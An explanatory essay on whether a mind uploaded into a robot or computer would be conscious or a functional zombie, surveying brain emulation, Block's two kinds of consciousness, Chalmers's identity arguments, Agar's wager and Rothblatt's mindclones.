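# Would a mind uploaded into a robot be conscious or a philosophical zombie?

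## What it means to upload a mind into a robot

Mind uploading is the hypothetical process of moving or copying a person's mind from a brain to a computer. The computer might control a robot or a simulated body in a virtual world. Nobody yet has the tools to try this with a human being. The idea attracts people mainly as a way to outlive the body, because a person might survive in a machine that has their memories, character and habits of thought.

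Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, forecast mind uploading in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Martine Rothblatt, founder of the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, thinks a person could live on in software that draws on the digital records of their life. Much of the argument over whether they are right comes from three philosophers. Ned Block, of New York University, doubts that performing the right computations is enough for experience. John Searle, who taught at Berkeley and died in 2025, devised the Chinese room, a thought experiment against the claim that running a program is enough for understanding. David Chalmers, also of New York University, made the philosophical zombie famous. This is an imaginary being physically identical to a conscious person but without any experience.

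In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) argues that an upload would be conscious if the computer simulated a conscious brain well enough. Although he is known for the philosophical zombie, he treats it as a logical possibility and does not expect engineers to build one.

Strictly speaking, an upload could not be a philosophical zombie, because a philosophical zombie is physically identical to a conscious person, and computer chips differ physically from a brain. An upload that behaved just like the person but felt nothing would be a functional zombie, a system that has the organisation and behaviour of a conscious person but is made of different parts and has no experience.

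Someone thinking of uploading wants to know whether they will survive. Chalmers splits this into two questions, whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person.

### Four kinds of uploading

In destructive uploading, technicians would freeze the brain, examine it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the record into a computer model of how neurons behave. Many people expect this to be feasible before the alternatives. Gradual uploading would use tiny devices that each attach to one neuron, learn to imitate it and then replace it, until no original neurons remain. Nondestructive uploading would copy the brain and leave it alive, perhaps using a scanner that works like functional MRI but is precise enough to track single neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons). In 2010, Chalmers did not expect such a scanner soon. In reconstructive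 uploading, a superintelligent AI would use video, writings, genetic material, medical scans and the testimony of friends to reconstruct something close to the original mind.

These labels overlap. Gradual uploading also destroys the brain, but piece by piece. A person who has their brain frozen at death, hoping that someone will scan it in a later century, is counting on destructive uploading after a long delay. The method matters most for identity, because it determines whether the original stays alive and whether an unbroken process links the brain to the machine. Whether the upload is conscious depends on the system that is running at the end.

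### Stored state and running process

Except in gradual uploading, the first product is a file. It might contain a connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections, along with whatever else the scan picked up. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that images of a whole human brain at synaptic resolution would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The file would do nothing until a computer used it to run a model.

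Surgery can show the difference between a brain's structure and its activity. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity ceases for a while. Long-term memory and personality survive without major damage. *Structural brain preservation*, a paper on keeping brains for future medicine, uses this as part of its evidence that the information behind them lies in the brain's structure and that the activity can stop and restart. Short-term memory probably depends more on the activity, so a scan of a preserved brain might miss a person's last thoughts. While the activity is stopped, the structure remains intact, but there is no reason to suppose that the patient is experiencing anything.

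It is less clear what the file would have to contain. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. They reached no clear consensus on which specific features, or which scale of detail, are critical.

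A brain emulation is a process in which a computer repeatedly calculates how each model neuron responds to the signals reaching it and passes the result to the neurons downstream. Running an emulation takes more than a wiring diagram. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that researchers also need to know how the neurons behave, including their firing rates and the properties of their synapses, and that they need recordings from living brains to find out. Without recordings, researchers have to infer these values from structure, which leaves many of them undetermined.

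The same report keeps the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail. A model that merely matches the outward behaviour is a simulation. Suppose that engineers train a language model on someone's diary, and a friend then asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. It will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory itself, or report that there was none. (When Chalmers writes of a good enough "simulation", he means an emulation in this sense.)

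The dispute about consciousness concerns the running emulation, and so far researchers have made real progress only in emulating small animals. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans* reproduce some basic behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain predict how certain circuits respond. The largest human brain sample mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. Researchers have identified roughly 16,000 cells in it and fully checked the tracing of 104 neurons.

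A robot body would give an emulation sensors and motors for interacting with the physical world. Light falls on a camera, and software converts the image into the signals that an eye would have sent down the optic nerve. The model's visual areas process these signals as the original brain would have. Later areas select a movement, the robot's arm moves, and the camera's view changes. Engineers can use this loop as a test, because if the robot moves differently from the original animal, the model is missing something. They would also have to provide substitutes for the rest of the body, including its hormones. Chalmers's description of a perfect upload allows for virtual surroundings as well as a physical robot.

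### Two kinds of consciousness

The word "consciousness" refers to several different things, and Block (1995) distinguished two of them in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. One is phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, such as the hurting of a toothache. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block admits that he cannot define the term without circularity, and that all anyone can do is point to examples.

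Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, controlling action and, in creatures that talk, reporting. Someone with a toothache has it when they can use the fact that the tooth hurts to conclude that a filling has come loose, decide to chew on the other side and tell the dentist where the pain is.

The feeling of pain and the use of the information it carries normally occur together. Block thinks they can separate, as when a person deep in conversation hears a pneumatic drill for some time before noticing it. The opposite case, access to information without experience, is the important one for uploading. In 1995, Block gave the example of a robot "computationally identical to a person" whose silicon brain supports no phenomenal consciousness. He believed such a robot was conceivable, but acknowledged that this was very controversial.

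An upload that worked properly would have access consciousness almost by definition, since it would reason, talk and act on what its sensors picked up. So talking to it couldn't settle whether it had experiences, unless we already had a theory connecting experience with behaviour or with the organisation behind it. We also have no instrument that detects experience, or "consciousness meter", as Chalmers calls it.

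### Functionalism and the biological view

Functionalism, one such theory, holds that what makes something a pain or a belief is the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, and wincing or moaning. On this account, a creature with a state in that role is in pain, whether the role is filled by nerve fibres or silicon circuits. Computational functionalism is narrower and holds that the right computation is enough for experience. An abacus and a pocket calculator can do the same sum with different parts, and a computational functionalist thinks that a brain and a computer could similarly have the same experience.

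On the biological view, consciousness requires some biological feature of brains beyond the computation they perform. The usual analogy is that a computer model of a rainstorm does not get anything wet. In his survey *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel associates this sort of view with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and Block.

Its supporters differ in how much they claim. Chalmers describes a strong form, on which no nonbiological system can be conscious. Block took a weaker position in a January 2026 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. He distinguishes a role, the pattern of what causes what, from its realizer, the mechanism that carries out the role, and he suspects that experience may require a particular kind of realizer. He does not think the material itself matters, so something with a different chemistry might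 suffice if its mechanisms were similar to those of neurons. He said he had no really strong evidence for the idea and called it only "equally plausible".

The rainstorm comparison makes the biological view easier to grasp but gives little reason to believe it. Chalmers replies that although a simulated rainstorm is not wet, some properties do carry over into a computer model. A simulated computer, for example, is a computer, because being one depends only on how the parts are organised. Chalmers believes that being conscious also depends only on this, a principle he calls organizational invariance. Block told Carroll that we don't know whether consciousness is like the rainstorm.

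Chalmers adds that no one can explain how either silicon or neurons could give rise to experience. He knows of no difference in principle that would allow neurons to do so but not silicon, so he concludes that we should by default allow that both can. This gives anyone who is certain that machines cannot be conscious some reason for doubt. The argument is weaker against Block, who is not certain, because people who do not know why neurons produce experience could hardly be expected to recognise the relevant difference if there were one. In his main argument, Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time.

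That argument depends on a precise definition of a good enough copy. Chalmers calls such a copy a functional isomorph, meaning a system whose parts affect one another in the same pattern as the parts of the original, whatever they are made of. In a perfect upload, each neuron has a computational counterpart that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and the counterparts are connected as the neurons were. The same holds for other cells, and for components inside the neurons, to the extent that they matter. Neuroscientists have not settled how much they do. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole circuits among the features whose importance researchers do not yet understand.

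All this assumes, as Chalmers states openly, that what neurons do can be computed. If a computer could not compute a neuron's response to its inputs, no program could be a functional isomorph of a brain. Block is willing to suppose that, leaving aside continuously varying quantities, a computer could compute the functions that the brain computes, but he denies that this answers the question about experience.

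An upload might lack experience because the scan missed something important or because neurons do something that no program can reproduce. In either case the machine would be a poor copy, and functionalists could accept the result without giving up their theory. They would have to give it up if an upload reproduced the brain's functional organization exactly and still felt nothing.

### Conscious, but the same person?

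Even if a perfect upload would be conscious, it might not be the person who was scanned. Chalmers imagines an identical twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and the same kinds of experience, so he is certainly conscious, but he is someone else. If a murderer kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead, though he allows that the twin's survival might be some consolation. Showing that an upload is conscious because it has the same organisation as the original therefore cannot show that the two are the same person.

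Whether the person survives depends more on whether the upload is conscious than the reverse. If the upload has no experience, the person arguably no longer exists, even if the machine has their memories and answers to their name. Chalmers concedes at most that the person would have a "zombified existence" of greatly diminished value.

He thinks by far the most plausible hypothesis is that full consciousness would remain throughout a gradual upload, and he is reasonably confident that the person would survive as well. He is inclined to be optimistic about destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before doing it.

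## Kurzweil's copy beside the living original

Kurzweil has fewer doubts than Chalmers. He thinks a person is a pattern of information that could pass from a brain to a machine without the person dying. In *The Singularity Is Near* he compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past the rocks in a stream. The water changes constantly, but the pattern persists. His body also keeps replacing its molecules, so he concludes that he cannot be the particular matter he consists of today.

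Kurzweil had already made the same point in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) with a story about a man called Jack. The philosopher Hauskeller (2012) retells it in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*. Jack starts with cochlear implants, then adds implants that process images and others that improve his memory. His friends admire the results and still recognise his self-deprecating humour and silly grin. Finally, technicians scan his whole brain, and electronic circuits take over its work. Nobody would say that Jack ceased to exist when he got any of the implants, so Kurzweil sees no reason to say that he did at the last step. He adds that Jack would still be Jack if he went from body to machine in one quick step.

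Hauskeller objects that the last operation is unlike the earlier ones. The implants change Jack while most of his brain keeps working, whereas the scan copies him. A copy can exist alongside its original, and Kurzweil saw that this was a problem for his view.

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil imagines that someone scans him in his sleep and builds a second Ray with all his memories. In the morning he is told that he now exists in a more durable form and that his old body and brain are no longer needed. He would object. The second Ray might fool everyone, but the first still exists, and their experiences differ from the moment the copy wakes. Kurzweil concludes that the copy is someone else, and accepts that destroying the original afterwards would be the end of him, however well the copy took his place.

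He then imagines engineers replacing his brain a little at a time. He is still there after each replacement. When they finish, no biological brain remains, and the machine is just like the one the overnight scan produced. It seems that the same machine would be Ray if the engineers built it in stages but a stranger if they built it all at once.

Kurzweil presents this as a real dilemma and responds by pointing again to the turnover of matter in a living body. Everyone's matter is gradually replaced, and we do not think this kills them, so he concludes that the continuity of the pattern must be what counts. He discusses the same two cases in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he calls the copy "You 2", and again relies on gradual replacement to preserve the person. This is hard to reconcile with the story of Jack, who was supposed to survive at any speed. It also means that having the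 pattern is not enough to make someone a particular person, since the overnight copy has it too.

### What Kurzweil concedes about consciousness

A living body replaces its molecules with others of the same kind, so the comparison helps Kurzweil only if a change of material does not harm experience. He discussed that question at MIT in 2006 with David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. In the transcript, *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006), Kurzweil separates apparent consciousness, which a machine has if it behaves convincingly enough, from subjective experience. He expected machines to achieve apparent consciousness by about 2029, but he conceded a good deal about subjective experience.

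Kurzweil said that nobody could build a consciousness detector without putting philosophical assumptions into it. He suggested that Searle would want it to check for human neurotransmitters, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett would want it to check for self-reflection. Kurzweil thinks that consciousness emerges from complex systems whatever they are made of, but he admitted that this view was not scientific. Passing even a very rigorous Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human, would not prove that the machine felt anything. He would accept anything that seemed conscious as conscious. He called this "a philosophical and not a scientific position" and, in *How to Create a Mind* (2012), a leap of faith.

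Gelernter argued that software is the wrong sort of thing to produce experience. A person with a pencil can carry out a program's instructions, and Gelernter could not see why a new consciousness should appear when he did so. Kurzweil replied that Gelernter was thinking of simple programs. He said a model of a brain would have 100 trillion connections computing at once, and consciousness might emerge from that complexity. But as Gelernter pointed out, running many processes at once only saves time, because a single slow computer could work through them in turn. Kurzweil gave a better reply later in the evening. He said each neuron is a little machine that shuffles chemicals, so if shuffling symbols could never produce understanding, it is hard to see how shuffling chemicals could.

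That reply shows that Gelernter's argument proves too much, but it doesn't show that a computer would be conscious. Gelernter thought it virtually impossible to build a conscious machine out of software, and he added that nobody was entitled to assume in advance that anything other than a living organism could be conscious. He compared the matter to the long search for a substitute for ultramarine, a pigment once available only from lapis lazuli. Chemists eventually made one, but no law had guaranteed that they would. When the moderator, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, asked each man what would change his mind, neither gave an answer.

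Kurzweil's one firm prediction was that people will come to believe machines that claim to be conscious, because the machines will be clever and will get angry with anyone who doubts them. He may well be right, but people's belief is poor evidence that the machines are conscious. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares their persuasiveness to a subprime lender's skill at convincing house buyers that they will easily cover the repayments. The upload need not be lying. If challenged, it would perform the machine equivalent of introspection and report, with every appearance of sincerity, that it was conscious, but a functional zombie would do exactly the same.

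Towards the end of the debate, Gelernter said that he could load a program onto a million computers, while a mind cannot be separated from its brain. Kurzweil answered that evolution had merely left out the downloading ports and that engineers would add them. If they do, copies will commonly exist alongside their originals, and people will have to decide who is who.

### BioDave and DigiDave

Suppose that Kurzweil is right about consciousness and that the copy has experiences of the same kind as the original. Chalmers uses the case of the living original to argue that the copy may still be someone else. Yesterday technicians uploaded Dave without harming him. Today there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. The argument has two premises:

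1. If the original brain survives the upload, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, he is not Dave when the upload destroys it.

It follows that DigiDave is not Dave after destructive uploading, and that Dave is dead.

The first premise rests on how we would treat BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave would go home to Dave's house and friends, and most people would think him entitled to, because he is Dave. DigiDave would presumably have some rights, but it is natural to deny him these. The second premise rests on DigiDave being the same in both cases. The same program runs on the same machine with the same memories, and it is hard to see how destroying a brain somewhere else could turn him into Dave. Kurzweil accepts both premises in his 2005 discussion of the overnight copy.

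One can resist the conclusion by attacking the second premise with a closest-continuer theory, which holds that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, if the relation is close enough. While BioDave is alive, he is the closest continuer. If the upload destroys the brain, DigiDave becomes the closest continuer and is therefore Dave. The drawback is that whether Dave survives as DigiDave depends on something outside DigiDave. Technicians might start DigiDave at noon and try to destroy the brain at the same moment, only for the equipment in another room to jam. The theory would then count DigiDave as a new person, though nothing about him would have been different had the equipment worked. Chalmers expects some people to find this unacceptable.

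The first premise is harder to deny. BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave as DigiDave does, so anyone who says DigiDave is Dave must say the same of BioDave. If both are Dave, they are the same person. But BioDave may be eating breakfast while DigiDave explores a virtual city, and one person cannot be both eating breakfast and not eating it.

The reply that Chalmers thinks is best for the optimist gives up the claim that the upload is identical to the original. It comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's discussion of fission in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In a fission case, surgeons separate the two halves of someone's brain and put them into different bodies, and both halves work well and keep many of the original person's traits. For the reason just given, the two resulting people cannot both be identical to the original, and there is no good reason to choose one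 over the other. Parfit says that the original is identical to neither but stands in a special relation to both, and that this relation is what matters in survival. The optimist can likewise say that Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave. They can also grant that DigiDave is not identical to Dave after destructive uploading, but deny that this is as bad as death.

If Dave survived equally well as BioDave and DigiDave, and both are alive, it is no longer obvious that BioDave alone should keep the house and the friends. Fission also offers BioDave less comfort than it offered Dave. Before the scan, Dave could look forward to two futures. BioDave has since had a day that DigiDave knows nothing about. An old copy in a computer would not make him any less afraid of a heart attack, because if he died next week, whatever he did and learned after the scan would be lost.

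Hauskeller resists the idea that a person could have several instances in the way a novel has several copies. On that view, if one copy of *Ulysses* burns, the novel survives in the others, so a mind that consisted of information should also survive in any accurate copy. He replies that this leaves out the reader. Two people absorbed in the same book at the same pace might for a while have all the same thoughts, but they would still be two people. He concludes that a self has a mind somewhat as a reader has a book, and that we can copy only information.

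A defender of the pattern view need not accept this objection, because it assumes a self beyond the contents of the mind, which they deny. Chalmers's molecule-for-molecule twin is a better objection, since it needs no theory of the self. One way to evade it is to hold, as the philosopher Arnold Zuboff does, that the experience of being oneself is literally the same thing wherever it occurs. Hauskeller has a good answer to this. The copy would then certainly be you, but so would everyone else alive, and you would have no need to upload.

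### One per cent a month

Chalmers's second argument points the other way. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the old part did. A month later they replace another 1%, and they continue for 100 months, a little over eight years, until nothing biological is left. Call the person at the start Dave 0 and the person after the last operation Dave 100. Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that Dave's consciousness stays the same throughout. (Whether it would is the subject of a later section.) His premises are:

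1. After each operation Dave is the same person as he was just before it.
2. If so, Dave 100 is the same person as Dave 0.

The second premise applies the rule that if a is b and b is c, then a is c, so a critic has to deny the first. That means saying that some operation kills Dave by changing 1% of his brain. Chalmers can then divide that operation into smaller ones, down to single neurons, and a critic who keeps denying the premise will end up saying that replacing one neuron can kill. Everyone loses neurons all the time, so on this view we might be dying without noticing.

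The argument has the same form as the puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but removing enough grains does not. Some critics therefore say that survival comes in degrees, so that Dave 41 survives almost completely as Dave 42 and hardly at all as Dave 100. On this view, the operations would slowly kill him over the 100 months. Chalmers finds degrees of survival counterintuitive and asks why anyone should think that Dave is slowly dying rather than still there. Our brains also replace their matter over the years, so if gradual replacement is slow death, we may all be dying in the same way.

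Hauskeller suggests that the self might survive up to some critical point and then vanish, just as water cooled one degree at a time from 20 °C stays liquid until it starts to freeze. Small steps can indeed end in an abrupt change. But anyone can see ice, while Dave's behaviour would never change, so nobody could locate the critical point or have any particular reason to believe in it. Hauskeller's case is stronger against Jack, whose last step replaced an entire brain, than against Dave, who never takes a step bigger than 1%.

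So far this shows at most that slow uploading preserves the person. Chalmers extends the result by speeding up the process. If Dave survives replacement over eight years, he should also survive it over a few hours, with the neurons still replaced one at a time. Suppose he is awake throughout. Replacing one neuron does not interrupt his consciousness, so it continues from each moment to the next as a single stream from beginning to end. Chalmers takes that to be an extremely strong reason to say that the same person is there at both ends. He then shortens the process to minutes and then to seconds. The limit is instant destructive uploading, in which the machine replaces the whole brain at once. If there is no difference in principle between a few seconds and an instant, Dave survives that as well, which contradicts the conclusion of the first argument.

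The argument is weakest at the final acceleration. Chalmers acknowledges that the case for a continuous stream is less secure once the machine is replacing large chunks of brain from one moment to the next. His opponents can say that preserving identity depends on the intermediate stages. Dave 42 inherits his identity from Dave 41, most of whose brain he still has, and an instant upload has no such predecessor. We tend to think a ship remains the same ship if a crew replaces its planks one by one, even within days, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers considers this argument the pessimist's best reply.

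This reply has a weakness too, because whether the repaired ship is "the same" may depend only on how we choose to use the word. Hauskeller and Chalmers agree that people seem to be different. If I am about to undergo the procedure, I want to know whether I'll wake up, and a convention about words can't settle that. The reply also has to explain why it matters so much that the stages overlap if the end product is the same in every detail.

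The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that even gradual uploading would work. Chalmers answers their objections in *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics. One objection is that destructive uploading might leave a person in Australia at one moment and in the United States at the next, without their having passed through the places in between, and objects do not move like that. Chalmers replies that some do, such as databases. Yale University moved from Wethersfield to New Haven, and he imagines that it did so by decree, without passing through the places in between. These examples show that there is no general rule against such jumps, but they leave open whether people are like universities, whose location depends partly on what everybody agrees it is, or more like chairs, whose location does not.

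Corabi and Schneider think gradual uploading has the same problem, because there must be some dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and the new being comes into existence. Chalmers believes they have misunderstood the procedure. On his account, a working system is present all along, first 100% biological, then 99%, then 98%, and if Dave moves to another place, he does so one neuron at a time.

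Their most interesting objection is about duplication. They argue that if gradual uploading preserves a continuous stream of consciousness, engineers could do it to two places at once, and the stream would have two continuations. Chalmers questions whether this is possible. Each new part has to exchange signals with what remains of the brain, so if two sets of replacements were both doing this, it would be most natural to count everything as one system. But he allows that such a system might later split into two independent ones, which he would treat as another case of fission, much like gradually dividing the brain of someone who is awake. This seems right, but it is a significant concession, because a stream of consciousness that can branch cannot by itself guarantee that the person at the end is identical to the person at the beginning. Gradual uploading has fewer problems than a scan,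 but it does not avoid all of them.

In the same reply, Chalmers considers the more radical view that there is no deep fact about survival. On this view, earlier and later selves are connected in various ways, including by memory, causal links and continuous experience, and we happen to care about some of these connections more than others. He is "somewhat more sympathetic" to this sort of view than to the idea of a deep further fact. He suspects that, if it is correct, our special concern for our own future has no rational basis, though he finds that concern impossible to give up. People who came to care about their future uploads as they now care about their future biological selves would then not be mistaken, and uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival. This would remove one objection to uploading, but only because ordinary survival would give people much less than they thought.

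### Agar's wager

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, thinks people can decide whether to upload without settling the metaphysics. Agar starts from Kurzweil's admission that science alone cannot settle questions about consciousness, so reasonable people can side with Searle. Anyone offered an upload must therefore bet. Agar models this choice on Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward is infinite.

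If you refuse to upload, you stay alive whoever is right, and you can still have any enhancements that leave your brain intact. If you upload and Kurzweil is right, you get a much longer life, free of disease, and a vastly greater intellect. If you upload and Searle is right, you are dead, and an unconscious machine has replaced you. Agar imagines someone who is 80% confident that Kurzweil is right. That is enough confidence to defend the view in a seminar, but Agar contends that the remaining 20% doubt, or even less, makes uploading irrational.

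Agar describes the outcomes only in words, so the numbers here are illustrative. If death is worth 0 and an enhanced biological life 100, the result depends on how much better the uploaded life would be.

| Choice | Kurzweil is right (80%) | Searle is right (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Upload, with the uploaded life worth 110 | 110 | 0 | 88 |
| Upload, with the uploaded life worth 150 | 150 | 0 | 120 |

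At these odds, uploading is the better bet if the uploaded life is worth more than 125. The break-even point falls as confidence in Kurzweil rises, to about 101 for someone who is 99% sure he is right. The mere possibility that Searle is right is therefore not enough to make uploading the worse bet, and Agar recognises that he has to show that the extra benefit is small. His wager, unlike Pascal's, has no infinite prize, so both the probabilities and the payoffs matter.

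Agar has two arguments that the benefit is small. The first is that a modestly enhanced person would already have a long and healthy life, learn languages with ease and play better bridge, and few of us have desires that only a superintelligence could satisfy. Similarly, most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, although the average winnings are the same, because the first million pays for most of what they want. His second argument is that a radical upgrade might change what we care about. Parents would be as horrified to learn that they will stop caring about their children as to learn that they will be unable to protect them. If such a change is a serious risk, the uploaded life could be worth less than 100, and there would be no reason to gamble on it.

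These considerations have some force, but they will not persuade everyone. A person who badly wants to understand the universe, or to live for ten thousand years, may reasonably value the uploaded life at 150 or 1,000, and at those values the wager favors uploading.

Agar's table leaves out the possibility that the upload is conscious but is someone else, which weakens Kurzweil's case. In one column the upload is conscious and is you, and in the other it is not conscious. Suppose you are 80% confident that the upload would be conscious and, if it is, 50% confident that it would be you. Your chance of surviving is then 40%, and the uploaded life has to be worth more than 250 before the bet makes sense. Anyone who finds BioDave's case hard to answer should use 40% rather than 80%.

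The speed that makes uploading attractive may also put consciousness at risk. Kurzweil expects uploads to think thousands or millions of times faster than we do, because signals travel at about 300 million metres per second in a computer and about 100 in the brain. Agar notes that the fastest things our brains do, such as working out where a tennis ball is going, are unconscious, and he wonders whether consciousness might be impossible above a certain speed. He has no evidence of such a limit. Engineers could avoid the danger by slowing the upload down, but it would then lose much of its advantage.

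The wager is different for someone who is dying. Suppose a patient's last few weeks are worth 2 on the same scale. With a 40% chance of survival and an uploaded life worth 150, uploading has an expected value of 60. It remains the better bet as long as the chance of survival is above about 1.3%, so even a convinced follower of Searle might choose it. Agar concedes that uploading could be rational for some terminally ill people. He expects few people to be in that position, because he thinks medicine will be raising life expectancy by more than a year per year well before uploading is possible. If this technological forecast is wrong, his argument will fail for many of the people offered an upload.

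People who arrange to have their brains preserved already face a version of this choice. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival how likely various methods were to ever be technically able to revive someone preserved by 2025. The average answer was 62% for brain emulation, 53% for repair with machines that work atom by atom and 23% for a less precise repair of the cells. These are guesses by people with a stake in the field, and they were told to assume that the organisations looking after the bodies would last long enough. But if repair has any real chance, even someone who is legally dead has something to gain from refusing an emulation. A cautious person could leave instructions to try repair first and to emulate only if that proves hopeless.

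If the original is kept alive after the copy is made, nobody has to die. Agar's objection then becomes a social one, since he doubts that ordinary humans could live on stable terms with uploads whose power kept growing. But if BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is not, Dave has avoided the risk of uploading and also missed its benefit, because his body is still ageing.

### Survey answers on survival

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can survive as a copy. The 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers included a question about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. According to Chalmers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% that the person dies. The survey had no question about uploading.

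Philosophers' answers mostly followed from their theories of personal identity. Among those who held that survival consists in psychological continuity, 67% called teletransportation survival and 22% called it death. Among those who held a biological view, on which the brain or organism has to survive, 12% called it survival and 70% called it death. So we can't learn which theory is true by counting the answers.

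In the 2020 survey, more philosophers considered teletransportation death (40.1%) than survival (35.2%), reversing the earlier result. The later survey covered a wider population of philosophers, so this may not mean that anyone changed their mind. When asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, a little over half of the respondents said it would be death, and just over a quarter said it would be survival. It makes sense that fewer chose survival for uploading, because the teletransporter rebuilds a living brain, whereas an upload could fail to be you either because it is not conscious or because it is somebody else.

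People who work on preserving brains are much more hopeful. McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 practitioners to imagine an emulation done as well as possible, for themselves or for someone they knew who had signed up for preservation. Thirteen mostly or fully expected it to be a genuine revival with continuity of experience, and three more leaned that way, or 73% in all. One was unsure, and five, or 23%, leaned against it or rejected it. The sample is small, and fewer than half of the 46 people invited took part. Most respondents had spent years in a field that depends on some form of revival being possible, so the doubts of nearly a quarter may be more telling than the majority's optimism.

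One of the practitioners pointed out that asking the emulations would not help, because a faithful copy would hold the opinion that the original held before the scan. A copy of someone who looked forward to uploading would be delighted to find itself running on a computer, while a copy of a sceptic would be distressed unless the sceptic had made peace with the idea beforehand.

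## Rothblatt's mindclone and the robot BINA48

Kurzweil's copy starts with a brain scan. Martine Rothblatt thinks the scan is unnecessary because people's photographs, messages and recordings already contain most of the information needed to make a copy. She made this case in *Virtually Human* (2014), which has an introduction by Kurzweil.

Rothblatt's proposal begins with a mindfile, the stored records of one person's life. The journalist Hiscott writes in *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones* that a mindfile includes videos, telephone transcripts, images and thousands of social media posts. Rothblatt told Hiscott that more than half of a typical American's memories and daily experiences probably already existed in digital form.

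The next ingredient is mindware, a program that can think and feel as people in general do. It would read the mindfile, infer the person's mannerisms, beliefs, attitudes and feelings, and adjust its own settings to match. Rothblatt compares this to moving the sliders in editing software. The result is a mindclone, which Rothblatt describes in *What Are Mindclones?* as a "functionally equivalent replica" of the person's mind. It would know that it was software, and while the person was alive the two would keep each other up to date. After the person died, the mindclone would continue, at first online and later perhaps in a robot or a body grown for it.

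Nobody had written any mindware when the book came out. Rothblatt expected the first fully conscious mindclone in about 20 years.

Rothblatt says that mindware without a mindfile would think and feel as little as a newborn baby, and that the mindfile provides the richness. On her account, then, the capacity for experience has to come from the mindware. If the mindware lacked that capacity, adding more video to the mindfile would make the mindclone a better likeness but would not make it feel anything.

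### Persuading the observers

Rothblatt believes mindware is achievable because human thoughts and emotions are "patterns amongst symbols", and a pattern can be the same in a brain and in a computer. This is a version of computational functionalism. Even if it is true, it supports her view only if the mindware has the right patterns. A brain emulation would copy them from the brain, whereas mindware would have to infer them from what the person said and did.

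Rothblatt would judge whether the mindware had succeeded by asking people who had dealt with the mindclone. She told Communications of the ACM that a system is cyberconscious if it has "persuaded observers" that it has an inner sense of who it is and of its place in the world. To reach the human level, it would also need autonomy, meaning its own way of deciding what is right, and empathy, the ability to put itself in someone else's mind. She thinks people can agree on whether consciousness is present even though it is subjective, and Hiscott likens reaching such agreement to a trial by jury.

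According to The Escapist, Rothblatt's book also proposes that the government certify mindware, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A cyberpsychologist would then lead a year-long process to confirm that the mindclone and the original were the same mind.

A year with a psychologist is a far more demanding test than a few minutes of chat, and people also judge each other by what they say and do. But even a unanimous jury could be wrong about whether a mindclone is conscious. Rothblatt's definition requires only what Kurzweil called apparent consciousness. *Mindclone Technoselves* (Rothblatt, 2013) describes software that reproduces "a close facsimile of the person's apparent consciousness".

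We also know that other people have brains like ours and that nobody designed them to convince us they are conscious. Mindware would be different. Rothblatt expects companies to develop it because customers prefer software with a human personality. A company with that motive has no reason to keep improving the software once customers are convinced.

### Rothblatt's proof of identity

Rothblatt also claims that the mindclone would be you. In an essay for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, she offers what she calls a proof. It runs roughly as follows:

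1. A person's identity consists of the key memories and characteristic patterns of thought stored in their brain.
2. The mindclone has the same memories and patterns of thought.
3. Therefore the mindclone has the same identity as the person.

Rothblatt appeals to the rule that if a = b and b = c, then a = c. But her second premise uses "same" to mean alike in content, as two copies of a newspaper are. Chalmers's molecule-for-molecule twin has all of his memories but is still someone else. The proof shows that the mindclone would be the same sort of person as the original, but a dying person wants to know whether they would survive as the mindclone.

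Rothblatt is bolder than Kurzweil, who decided that a copy made overnight would be someone else. She thinks of identity as a fuzzy cloud that covers every place where a person's characteristics occur, so one person can be in a body and on a server at once. She thinks this seems odd only because nobody has experienced it, just as the constant speed of light seemed odd before Einstein. The comparison is generous to her view, because physicists could measure the speed of light, while nobody has suggested a way to measure whether a patient should expect to wake up as a mindclone.

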